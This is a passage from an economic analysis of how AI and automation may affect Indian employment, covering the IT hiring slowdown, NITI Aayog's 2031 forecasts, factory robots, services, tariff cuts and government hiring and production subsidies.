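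The boom is a serious problem for the World Bank's study because it almost exactly matches the study's "before" period, August 2020 to November 2022. Software developers are highly exposed to AI and were also in unusual demand during those years, so a return to normal hiring would look like an effect of AI. The timing is also suspicious, because adverts fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but Indian firms hardly used generative AI until mid-2024. Foreign clients may have cut their orders sooner, though few companies anywhere had reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

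However, one of the Bank's checks suggests that the boom does not fully explain why more exposed occupations fell behind. When the economists let business services follow a separate path after November 2022, these occupations still fell behind, with β at −0.22 compared with −0.28 in the basic model. If the gap had come only from a correction in IT and office services, this check would have removed most of it.

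The effects of overhiring should also have worn off by now. If 13 per cent of staff leave each year, a company with 20 per cent more people than it needs can clear the surplus in less than a year and a half by not replacing them. The boom is therefore a good explanation for weak hiring in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2026.

### Has foreign demand been weak?

Demand for the largest companies' services has been weak. Listed IT companies' revenue growth fell from double digits during the pandemic to single digits in 2023-24 and 2024-25, according to Mishra and colleagues. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes the weakness to economic uncertainty, geopolitics and pressure on prices from AI. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) describes hiring as subdued despite the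 increase in staff.

The rise in computer-services exports is evidence against weak demand as the explanation for hiring across the whole industry, at least until mid-2025. AI may itself be one reason revenue is growing slowly. Suppose clients learn that AI makes programming cheaper, so they insist on paying 10 per cent less for each project but order 11 per cent more projects. The company's revenue stays about the same. If its staff also stays the same, each worker completes 11 per cent more projects, but revenue per worker doesn't change. In its accounts, the company appears to have weak demand and no gain from AI.

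Profit margins fit that account. TCS's operating margin stayed at 24 per cent and Infosys's at 21 per cent in July to September 2026, as AI helped to offset rising costs (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). The companies do not seem to be keeping large savings from AI as profit. Some have probably gone to clients, as optimists hoped, but clients have not yet ordered enough extra work to bring back rapid hiring.

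### US policy and foreign companies' own offices

American visa and trade policy changed too late to have started the slowdown. The United States introduced a $100,000 fee in September 2025 for new H-1B visas, which Indian IT companies use to send engineers to clients. Its tariffs apply to goods, not software services. Both may have made clients more cautious since then. The visa fee could also increase employment in India, where engineers who cannot move to the United States can often do the same work.

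Foreign companies' own Indian offices, known as global capability centres, explain more. A bank that once hired TCS can use such an office to employ Indian engineers itself. The industry added 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, but the five largest IT services companies added only about 3,000 in the first half of that year, and HCLTech added 541 in the second half. So most of the growth must have come from other employers, including smaller IT companies and foreign companies' offices. An office that bills its parent company abroad is also exporting, so exports can rise while the largest Indian companies barely grow.

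The shift does not explain the fall in adverts. If a bank's own office, rather than TCS, advertises for a developer, Lightcast still records the advert.

Weak hiring at TCS and Infosys is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect on the industry. Overhiring probably caused much of the early fall in job adverts, and foreign companies' offices have drawn jobs away from the biggest IT firms. AI better explains why occupations exposed to it fell behind even outside business services, and why firms say it has reduced their hiring. Any estimate of how much of the slowdown AI caused is still a guess.

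### NITI Aayog's forecasts for 2031

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published two forecasts with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG in *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*. One assumes that India carries on as it is, and the other that government, companies and universities act quickly to train people for work with AI.

| Employees | 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with rapid action |
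|---|---|---|---|
| Technology services | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

Technology services would therefore lose 1.5 to 2 million jobs in NITI Aayog's bad forecast, or gain 2 to 2.5 million in its good one. NITI Aayog also writes of up to 4 million new opportunities in the technology sector, but this appears to be the difference between the 10 million jobs in the good forecast and the 6 million in the bad one. Even with growth in customer service included, the good forecast shows a gain of only 2.6 to 3.6 million jobs from 2023.

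The starting point is also doubtful. NITI Aayog puts the number of technology workers in 2023 at 7.5 to 8 million, far above the 5.4 million in the World Bank's report, so it must be using a broader definition. It also states that the sector employs 13 per cent of India's workforce, but 8 million people would be less than 1.5 per cent.

The bad forecast, in which employment falls from about 7.75 million to 6 million, is plausible. It would happen if output per worker rose by 29 per cent and clients bought no more work than they do now. In BCG's pilot projects with more than 35 clients, AI raised productivity in software development by 10 to 20 per cent overall, and by 50 to 60 per cent for simple applications. AI agents can now do much more than the tools in those pilots, so a gain of 29 per cent no longer looks high. Job losses would be smaller if clients ordered more software.

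The good forecast requires employment to grow by about 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2031. Employment grew at that rate until 2025, but growth has since slowed to 2.3 per cent. If the slower rate continues, Nasscom's figure of 5.95 million jobs will rise to about 6.7 million by March 2031, an increase of roughly 700,000. NITI Aayog expects retraining to account for much of the difference, but only 4 per cent of the firms in ICRIER's survey had given AI training to more than half their staff in the previous year.

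### How much of India's jobs problem this industry can explain

India needs about 80 million more jobs over the next decade to employ new entrants at today's participation rate. Losing 2 million technology jobs would raise that to 82 million, while gaining 4 million would provide 5% of the jobs needed. Even if every technology job supported two others, the total loss would be 6 million.

Losing 2 million jobs over eight years would lower India's annual employment growth by about 0.04 percentage points, a change too small for the Periodic Labour Force Survey to detect. Total employment could keep rising even if India lost a quarter of its technology jobs, and there could still be far too little work for people leaving farms if it kept them all.

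The effect on graduates would be proportionally much larger. High-skill wage employment outside farming has grown by about 1.3 million jobs a year, and a loss of 250,000 technology jobs a year would cancel nearly a fifth of that growth. In NITI Aayog's optimistic forecast, technology and customer service would add between 325,000 and 450,000 jobs a year. Those jobs would greatly help people with the right skills, but they would employ fewer than one in ten of each year's new graduates.

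## Whether factories, construction and local services can employ the young, and what policy can change

Even in NITI Aayog's optimistic forecast, technology and customer service would employ only a small minority of young Indians. Most will need work in factories, construction or local services. If these sectors keep adding jobs at the pace ICPP found between 2018-19 and 2025, services will add about 47 million over the next decade, manufacturing (with mining and utilities) 23 million, and construction 17 million. These 87 million non-farm jobs, which include a lot of self-employment, slightly exceed the 80 million that new entrants need at today's participation rate, but fall well short of the 138 million India needs if a tenth of its workers also leave farming.

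Workers who leave farming do not always earn much more. Farming produces about a sixth of India's output with more than two-fifths of its workers, according to Ranade, so the average non-farm worker produces nearly four times as much as the average farm worker. Much of that difference comes from machinery and highly educated staff, and little of it reaches labourers as pay. Men in casual work, which includes farm and building labour, earned an average of 455 rupees a day in 2025, one rupee less than the year before.

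### Export factories

Export factories are the traditional way for a poor country to employ people who leave farming. A garment factory can train someone with little schooling fairly quickly and sell to a market much larger than India's own. India has only 1.8 per cent of world exports, according to IANS, so it has plenty of room to win customers from other exporting countries.

The case is stronger if, as Morgan Stanley's economists claim, each manufacturing export job creates two more elsewhere. A factory needs trucks, packaging and repairs, and its workers spend their wages in local shops. If the ratio holds, about 27 million new export jobs, together with the jobs they create elsewhere, would be enough to employ everyone entering the workforce over the next decade. In a later note, the bank said labour-intensive manufacturing would have to play a larger role in creating jobs, according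 to KNN India.

The ratio may not hold for the country as a whole. A driver who moves from Bihar to work for a factory in Tamil Nadu fills a new job there, but India gains a job only if someone replaces him in Bihar or he had little work before. The ratio also depends on the product. A phone plant that imports most of its parts creates less work for Indian suppliers than a garment factory that buys Indian cloth.

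A more serious objection is that modern factories need fewer people for the same output. Suppose an export industry employs 10 million people and doubles its output in ten years, while output per worker rises by 5 per cent a year. It would need only 23 per cent more workers, or 2.3 million. If each of those jobs led to two others, the total would be about 7 million, which is useful but less than a tenth of what India needs.

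India's electronics production has grown nearly seven-fold since 2014-15, and annual phone exports have risen from $260 million in 2015 to $29.6 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Morgan Stanley sees India's manufacturing output tripling to 15 trn by 2035*. Yet manufacturing's share of all workers fell from 12.1 to 11.4 per cent between 2017-18 and 2023-24, according to The Federal's *Why cash-rich India Inc could be bigger beneficiary of job scheme ELI*. The share fell partly because farm employment grew, and the number of factory workers still rose. But labour-intensive industries also make up a shrinking share of formal employment, according to Hindustan Times' *EPFO data* (2026).

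Official forecasts of jobs from export factories have been far too high before. In an economic survey published before the pandemic, the Government of India urged the country to copy China by assembling products for the world. It forecast 40 million well-paid jobs by 2025 and 80 million by 2030, according to a copy on the website TaxGuru. Manufacturing, mining and utilities together added only 9 to 10 million wage jobs between 2018-19 and 2025.

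Not all export factories pay well. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for a foreign brand in the southern city of Karur. After ten years she earns $90 a month for a six-day week. That is about 8,600 rupees, or 330 rupees a day, compared with an average of 299 rupees for women in casual work in 2024. Her job is much steadier than day labour, but if her pay is typical, it helps explain why factories have not drawn more women away from farms.

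### Robots in Indian factories

Kirubakaran has worn a head-mounted camera at work three times. An NPR reporter, not her employer, told her that the footage will help train robots to do her job. A video of textile workers wearing such cameras spread widely in India in April 2026. In June, Devadasan reported in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (2026) that people were also earning money by filming their housework.

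Some factory workers are paid for the footage. Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭* (2026), which contains a Chinese translation of a Financial Times article, reports that a 26-year-old who irons clothes at another textile factory in Karur earns about $100 a month extra for it, more than Kirubakaran's entire wage. Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the government, worries that robots will replace unskilled workers at the same time as AI unsettles the IT industry.

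So far India has very few robots. Its factories installed almost 10,500 in 2025, 15 per cent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 in the same year. Carmakers and their suppliers took 45 per cent of India's new robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report, so robots have spread mainly in an industry that already used a lot of machinery.

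The International Federation of Robotics counted 52,570 robots at work in India, according to Devdiscourse's *India's Robotic Revolution*. Industrial Automation India's *Robot Density India vs Global* (2026) gives a density of about 30 robots per 10,000 employees. That implies fewer than 18 million employees, so the figure must leave out most small workshops. The density is about 8 if all of the roughly 66 million people who work in manufacturing are included. The world average is 152 and South Korea's density is 1,066, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026). The federation seems to have changed how it counts employees, since its earlier world average was 162 and the number of robots has grown since then.

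India's robot installations have grown by 27 per cent a year since 2020. If that growth continued until 2035, Indian factories would install about 490,000 more robots. If each robot did the work of five people, they would replace about 2.4 million workers, or less than 4 per cent of those now in manufacturing. That would be a serious loss for those workers, but small compared with the 23 million jobs manufacturing would add at its recent pace.

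This estimate assumes that robots will remain like those that weld car bodies. The robots that footage from India is meant to train would be able to fold, pack and sew, and could spread much faster if they became cheap. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology and work at the Aapti Institute, told NPR that "humans are cheaper to run than robots". Ravi Shankar, whose company Objectways collects footage in Karur, agrees that robots will cost more than workers in India, where electricity is also expensive and unreliable in many places.

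Low wages protect Indian factory workers from robots for now, but they could stop doing so within the decade if robots become both cheap and dexterous. One household robot already sells for $20,000. If a factory version at that price could run day and night for five years at Kirubakaran's speed, it would do the work of about three people on her hours, whose wages over that time would come to roughly $17,000. It would lose money even before electricity and repairs, and few machines could keep up that pace. At half the price, it would pay for itself by doing the work of two people.

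Robots abroad may affect Indian factory jobs sooner than robots in India do, because a Chinese factory that automates can keep orders that rising Chinese wages would otherwise have pushed to India. Indian robot statistics would not show those lost orders.

### Construction

Construction can hire large numbers of men straight from farms, and AI directly threatens few of its jobs. The World Bank ranks 18 sectors in emerging economies by the share of earnings that goes to jobs exposed to AI, and only transport and farming rank below construction. Bricklaying varies from site to site, which makes it hard for a robot, but cheap machines could eventually take over simpler lifting and carrying.

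Construction's main weakness as a source of jobs is that its workers constantly need new projects. If India builds the same number of roads and flats each year, the industry needs roughly the same number of workers, so building has to keep growing to employ more. If builders also become more productive, it has to grow faster still. Demand depends on government spending and on how many families, including those of IT workers, can afford a home.

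Construction also pays poorly. Wages for casual male labour barely changed in 2025, which suggests that contractors can still hire plenty of men at the existing rate. Construction can employ people who leave farming, but it offers little to a young person with a degree.

### Shops, hotels, care and delivery work

Services have created more non-farm jobs in South Asia than manufacturing has, but governments have aimed few industrial policies at services, according to the World Bank's *Region needs reforms to create enough jobs, accelerate growth* (2026). The Bank recommends more attention to tourism, cities and digital services. Hotels and restaurants employ people with very different levels of education, including cooks, cleaners, guides and drivers, often in places with few factories.

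AI may affect shops more than hotels. Among the World Bank's 18 sectors, sales ranks fifth for earnings exposed to AI, and hotels and restaurants twelfth. A chatbot can answer questions about a phone or take an order, but people still have to stock shelves and clean rooms. Online shopping could also move work from small shops to warehouses, where robots work better because the layout is predictable. Shop work already offers many people little improvement, since service and sales employees earned a median of 328 rupees a day in ICPP's data.

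Health and elder care are safer from AI. The World Bank counts doctors among the workers whom AI is likely to help, and bathing or lifting a frail patient requires a person or a very capable robot. India will also have many more old people. But relatives, mostly women, do much of this work unpaid, and few families can afford to hire a trained carer. Care will become a large source of wage work only if the state or insurers pay for much of it.

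Delivery and ride-hailing apps let a young person start earning within days. But almost anyone with a phone and a motorbike can join, so new riders compete with existing ones for orders, which holds down what each can earn. The World Bank ranks transport among the sectors least exposed to AI, but the index behind the ranking barely accounts for self-driving vehicles. Crowded Indian streets will probably delay these vehicles, and drivers' low pay gives companies less reason to buy them.

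### Data centres and data labelling

AI creates some jobs in data centres. Companies plan more than 6,500 megawatts of new capacity in Mumbai, Hyderabad and Chennai, according to NITI Aayog. Construction will employ many people for a few years, but a finished data centre needs mostly technicians, guards and cleaners. Even at ten permanent staff per megawatt, a generous assumption, the planned centres would employ only about 65,000 people.

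Collecting data for robots will not employ large numbers of people either. Objectways has about 700 staff and records around 1,500 hours of video a day, according to Huxiu. If developers bought 10 million hours a year from India, they would need about 22 companies of that size, with some 15,000 staff in total. Labelling text and images employs more people, but AI can increasingly label data itself. Still, a single such employer makes a difference in a town like Karur, which has few other office jobs.

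### Cutting tariffs on parts and materials

Indian factories often pay tariffs on imported zips, microchips or chemicals, while their foreign competitors may not. South Asia's tariffs on such inputs are twice as high as those in other emerging economies, according to the World Bank's *Trading protection for jobs in South Asia*. Removing India's tariffs on inputs would make its exports cheaper without a subsidy.

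The Bank's economists studied 33 episodes in which countries made unusually large tariff cuts, and found that employment usually rose significantly afterwards. In their review of 83 studies, young and skilled workers were the most likely to benefit, and tariff cuts on inputs brought larger gains than general cuts. However, governments rarely cut tariffs sharply without changing other policies, and they may choose to do it when the economy is already improving, so some of the extra employment may have other causes.

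The Bank also reports that sectors with tariffs below 5 per cent generated more than three-quarters of South Asia's employment growth over the past decade while employing only a third of its workers. This is much weaker evidence for cutting tariffs, because most of those sectors are probably services such as construction and IT, and tariffs apply only to goods.

The Bank's model of the whole economy gives a more cautious estimate. If South Asian countries halved the gap between their import costs and those of other emerging economies, exports and imports would grow by double digits and income per person would rise by 1.2 per cent. If retraining or lighter regulation also made it 5 per cent cheaper for workers to change jobs, the gain would double.

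The Bank did not publish a jobs figure for this result. At India's recent employment elasticities of 0.2 to 0.38, a 1.2 per cent rise in output would come with about 1.4 to 2.6 million more jobs of all kinds, and a rise twice as large with 2.8 to 5.3 million. These would be one-off increases. Freer trade might make workers more productive instead of increasing their number, in which case these estimates are too high.

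Tariff cuts would cost the government little, because total tax revenue stayed broadly flat during past cuts. They would be politically difficult, because about 39 per cent of South Asia's workers are in sectors with tariffs above 30 per cent, mostly farming. The Bank recommends cutting tariffs on inputs first and lowering the highest tariffs slowly, which would help factories without exposing farmers to a sudden surge in imports.

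### Paying companies to hire

The government also pays companies to hire staff, under a scheme called the employment-linked incentive. It aims to support more than 35 million jobs between August 2025 and July 2027, including 19.2 million for people new to formal work, according to PM India's *Union Cabinet approves Employment Linked Incentive (ELI) Scheme*. All of these are wage jobs registered with the provident fund. The scheme's budget is 994 billion rupees, or about 28,000 rupees a job.

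Under the PM-VBRY scheme, first-time employees receive up to 15,000 rupees in two instalments. Employers receive up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional worker for two years, or four years in manufacturing. About 7.2 million first-time employees had joined the formal workforce under the scheme after a year, according to Prokerala's *Over 72 lakh workers join formal workforce under PM-VBRY in first year* (2026). In June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already credited the scheme with nearly 7 million new jobs, according to The Pioneer's *PM disburses Rs 2,400 cr under PM-VBRY; Noida hosts regional outreach event* (2026).

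Earlier enrolment figures don't support that claim. The provident fund enrolled 11.4 million new members in 2024-25, before the subsidy existed, according to The Federal. About 979,000 people joined in July 2025, the month before the subsidy began, according to the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *EPFO Records Addition of 21.04 Lakh Net Members during July 2025* (2025). The scheme has averaged only 600,000 people a month. Not every new member qualifies for it, so the figures don't show that hiring fell. But all 7.2 million people could have found the same jobs without the subsidy.

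By February 2026 the scheme had also enrolled 11.4 million employees who were re-entering the workforce, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. These people had held formal jobs before, and some may have only changed employers. More than 80 per cent of the subsidised establishments have fewer than 25 workers, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi to disburse incentives worth 2,400 crore rupees under PM-VBRY* (2026). Some of these establishments may be registering workers they already had, which gives those workers a pension but adds no jobs.

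The payment to employers is better designed, because it covers only additional workers. But if a company with 100 staff planned to grow to 110 and the subsidy persuades it to hire two more, the government pays for 12 jobs, 10 of which would have been created anyway. Companies that were already going to expand collect most of the money. BasisPoint Insight's *Ambition Meets Risk In India's Employment Linked Incentive Scheme* warns that the high salary limit makes this worse, since better-paid workers were more likely to find jobs without help.

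The government had released 20.7 billion rupees to 67,369 establishments by June 2026, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 3,707 First-Time Employee Beneficiaries*. At the maximum rate for six months, that money would cover about 1.1 million jobs, compared with a target of 25.9 million for this part of the scheme. The final number of jobs will be much higher because payments lag behind hiring.

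Two earlier hiring subsidies cost India about 194 billion rupees in total. The Federal argues that they failed, citing a fall in new provident fund members from 13.9 million in 2018-19 to 11.4 million in 2024-25. The pandemic could explain part of that fall, and hiring might have been even weaker without the subsidies. A more serious problem is that The Federal found no official count of the jobs the subsidies added.

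Provident fund figures will soon become even harder to interpret. In September 2026 the government raised the salary below which membership is compulsory from 15,000 to 25,000 rupees a month. According to Business Standard's *EPFO wage ceiling raised to ₹25,000 for better social security net* (2026), this will bring in 5.1 million more employees. Presumably nearly all of them already have jobs.

### Paying companies to produce

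Production-linked incentives reward companies for selling more goods made in India. The government said in 2022 that they could create 6 million jobs in five years. After four years they had created 1.2 million, according to Business Today's *The doubtful job promise* (2025). That figure includes indirect jobs, so applying Morgan Stanley's multiplier to it would count them twice.

The government had paid out only about 11 per cent of the budget by then, so the programme may still do more. But some of the 1.2 million jobs would have come anyway. Policy Circle's *PLI scheme needs a jobs reset, not just exports success* notes that electronics companies were already moving production between countries, and that nobody knows how much of the growth the incentives caused. The World Bank found that export-promotion measures in South Asia were not associated with significantly higher exports.

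| Programme | Target | Result so far | Would the jobs have existed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring subsidy | Over 35 million formal wage jobs by July 2027 | 7.2 million first-time employees in one year | Probably most of them |
| Production incentives | 6 million jobs in five years | 1.2 million in four years, direct and indirect | Some, especially in electronics |
| Internships | 10 million places in five years | Still a pilot in July 2025 | An internship is not a lasting job |
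| Support for traditional artisans | 3 million registrations in four years | 3 million in two years | Nearly all, since artisans already work |

The artisan figures come from Lokmat Times' *30 lakh registrations under PM Vishwakarma Yojana in 2 years* (2026). The scheme beat its registration target, but better tools and cheaper loans may raise an artisan's income without creating a job for anyone else.

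### The 2025 labour codes

In November 2025 India replaced 29 labour laws with four labour codes. Companies with fewer than 300 workers can now lay people off without government permission, up from fewer than 100 before. Supporters expect factories to grow, because owners no longer have a reason to stay just below 100 workers. Trade unions fear the change will make jobs less secure.

Companies had already found a way round the old laws by using contract workers, whom an outside agency employs and a factory can dismiss easily. Their share of formal manufacturing workers rose from 38 to 41 per cent between 2018-19 and 2022-23, according to NCAER's *Government has made welcome moves to create employment*. If the old limit was the main reason for using them, factories should now hire more people directly. That might give workers better contracts without adding many jobs.

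It is too early to measure the labour codes' effect. They took effect three months after the hiring subsidy began, so either could explain a rise in factory employment in 2026. A useful test would be whether the number of factories employing between 100 and 300 people has risen. The codes cannot do much for the great majority of Indian workers, who are self-employed or work for very small businesses.

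### Training and internships

Training helps if companies have vacancies they cannot fill, but less if there are too few vacancies, because a trained applicant may take a job that someone else would have had. India has both problems. Its shortage of medium-skill jobs suggests that training alone will disappoint many people, although better electricians and nurses might let businesses expand.

The government promised 10 million internships at 500 top companies over five years. Kumar, a former research fellow at Harvard, calculates that each company would have to take 4,000 interns a year, which is more people than many of them employ. Spending more on the same courses at the state's industrial training institutes would not fix their problems either. Kumar argues that the institutes have failed for years to teach what employers want, and that they concentrate on factory trades when most new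 jobs are in services.

The case for apprenticeships is stronger where AI has taken over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. Companies risk losing the people they train to competitors, so a subsidy for training makes more sense than one for hiring in general. The government could pay only for beginners who complete a recognised programme. Completion would also be easier to check than whether a job would have existed without the subsidy.

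### Public work and income support

The number of jobs created by public employment is easier to estimate, because the government knows how many people it pays. India guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year under a 2005 law, and a replacement passed in December 2025 raised this to 125. That is less than half a year's work for one person in each household. The work supports families when farms need few workers, but it does not replace a permanent job and offers little to an unemployed graduate.

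The state could also hire more nurses, teachers and carers. Employing a million of them at 15,000 rupees a month would cost 180 billion rupees a year, so the hiring subsidy's budget would cover their salaries for about five and a half years. Most of these jobs would not exist without the money, unlike many of the subsidised ones. But India would have to keep paying the salaries after that budget ran out, and 1 million jobs is little more than a tenth of the non-farm jobs the country now adds each year.

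Income support creates few jobs directly. It keeps up demand when people lose their wages, and it lets them look longer for suitable work, which might raise measured unemployment. India already gives free grain to more than 800 million people, according to The Federal. Morgan Stanley's economists expect that governments may have to redistribute more if joblessness worsens, according to Vajiram & Ravi. A call-centre agent who lost her job to AI may not need grain, but a cash payment would help her pay rent.

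### Should India speed up AI or steer it?

NITI Aayog wants India to adopt AI quickly, and proposes a national mission to teach AI in schools and universities, attract foreign researchers and retrain existing workers on a vast scale. The best argument for adopting AI quickly is that foreign clients will use it whatever Indian exporters do.

Some of NITI Aayog's evidence for optimism is poor. It cites a World Economic Forum projection that 69 million new roles will be created worldwide by 2027, while 83 million existing jobs face disruption. If disruption means those jobs disappear, the projection is a net loss. NITI Aayog's plan also depends on retraining people about as fast as AI changes their work. Amit Basole told NPR that he doubted India had the "policy agility" to do this, and the record of the training institutes supports him.

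Nageswaran and Acemoglu would rather steer AI towards uses that help workers. The aim is attractive, but a tool that helps workers can also replace them. A program that drafts replies helps a call-centre agent until her manager lets it send them without her. Officials could not judge every purchase of such software, and Indian officials have no say over whether an American bank keeps its call centre in Pune.

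Steering is much more practical where the government pays. It can buy AI that lets nurses screen more patients, and it can commission farm advice in languages that private companies neglect. It could also tie employment to production incentives, which now reward a company equally whether it hires 100 people or buys robots. But if this led factories to use more labour than they need, they might lose export orders.

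Indian employers save little by replacing a worker who earns $90 a month, so they face less market pressure to automate physical work than employers in rich countries do. Low wages already affect what some of them want robots for. Shankar told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber, removing chilli stems and cleaning solar panels in remote places, while his foreign clients are more interested in repetitive factory work.

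The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Exporters and small businesses have good reason to adopt AI fast, and public money can favour tools that assist staff. The two sides mainly disagree about large domestic employers such as banks and telecoms companies, which do not depend on foreign clients and could save a lot on office staff. Slowing their adoption of AI would protect some jobs but keep prices higher for everyone else. Stronger competition looks like the better policy, because it would force these companies to pass on their savings to customers, who could spend the money on other things.

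### What these gains add up to

The table combines the figures above for the next decade. They are rough, and several depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The hiring subsidy estimate assumes that 10 to 20 per cent of its 25.9 million additional jobs are truly new and will last. The export estimate assumes 5 million more factory jobs than the recent pace would produce, and two further jobs for each of those.

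| Source of change, 2026–2036 | Jobs, mostly non-farm work |
|---|---|
| Sectors keep growing at their recent pace | +87 million |
| Tariff cuts, with or without easier job changes | +1 to 5 million |
| Hiring subsidy | +3 to 5 million |
| Data centres and robot training data | About +0.1 million |
| AI removes a quarter of the most replaceable jobs | −5 to −10 million |
| Factory robots | −2 million |
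| Total without an export boom | About 79 to 90 million |
| Export boom | +15 million |
| Total with an export boom | About 94 to 105 million |

Without an export boom, India would create roughly the 80 million jobs that new entrants need, with little or nothing to spare. Even a boom would leave it more than 30 million jobs short of the 138 million it needs to employ new entrants and move a tenth of its workers off farms. The totals with a boom are probably too high, because tariff cuts would create some of the same export jobs.

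Whether these sectors keep adding jobs at their recent pace matters far more than any single policy. If they added jobs a fifth more slowly than they have since 2018-19, India would gain about 17 million fewer jobs, a shortfall larger than the number the export boom would provide. Even at the recent pace, only about 53 million of the 87 million new jobs would be wage jobs, because about two in five of the non-farm jobs India added between 2018-19 and 2025 were self-employment.
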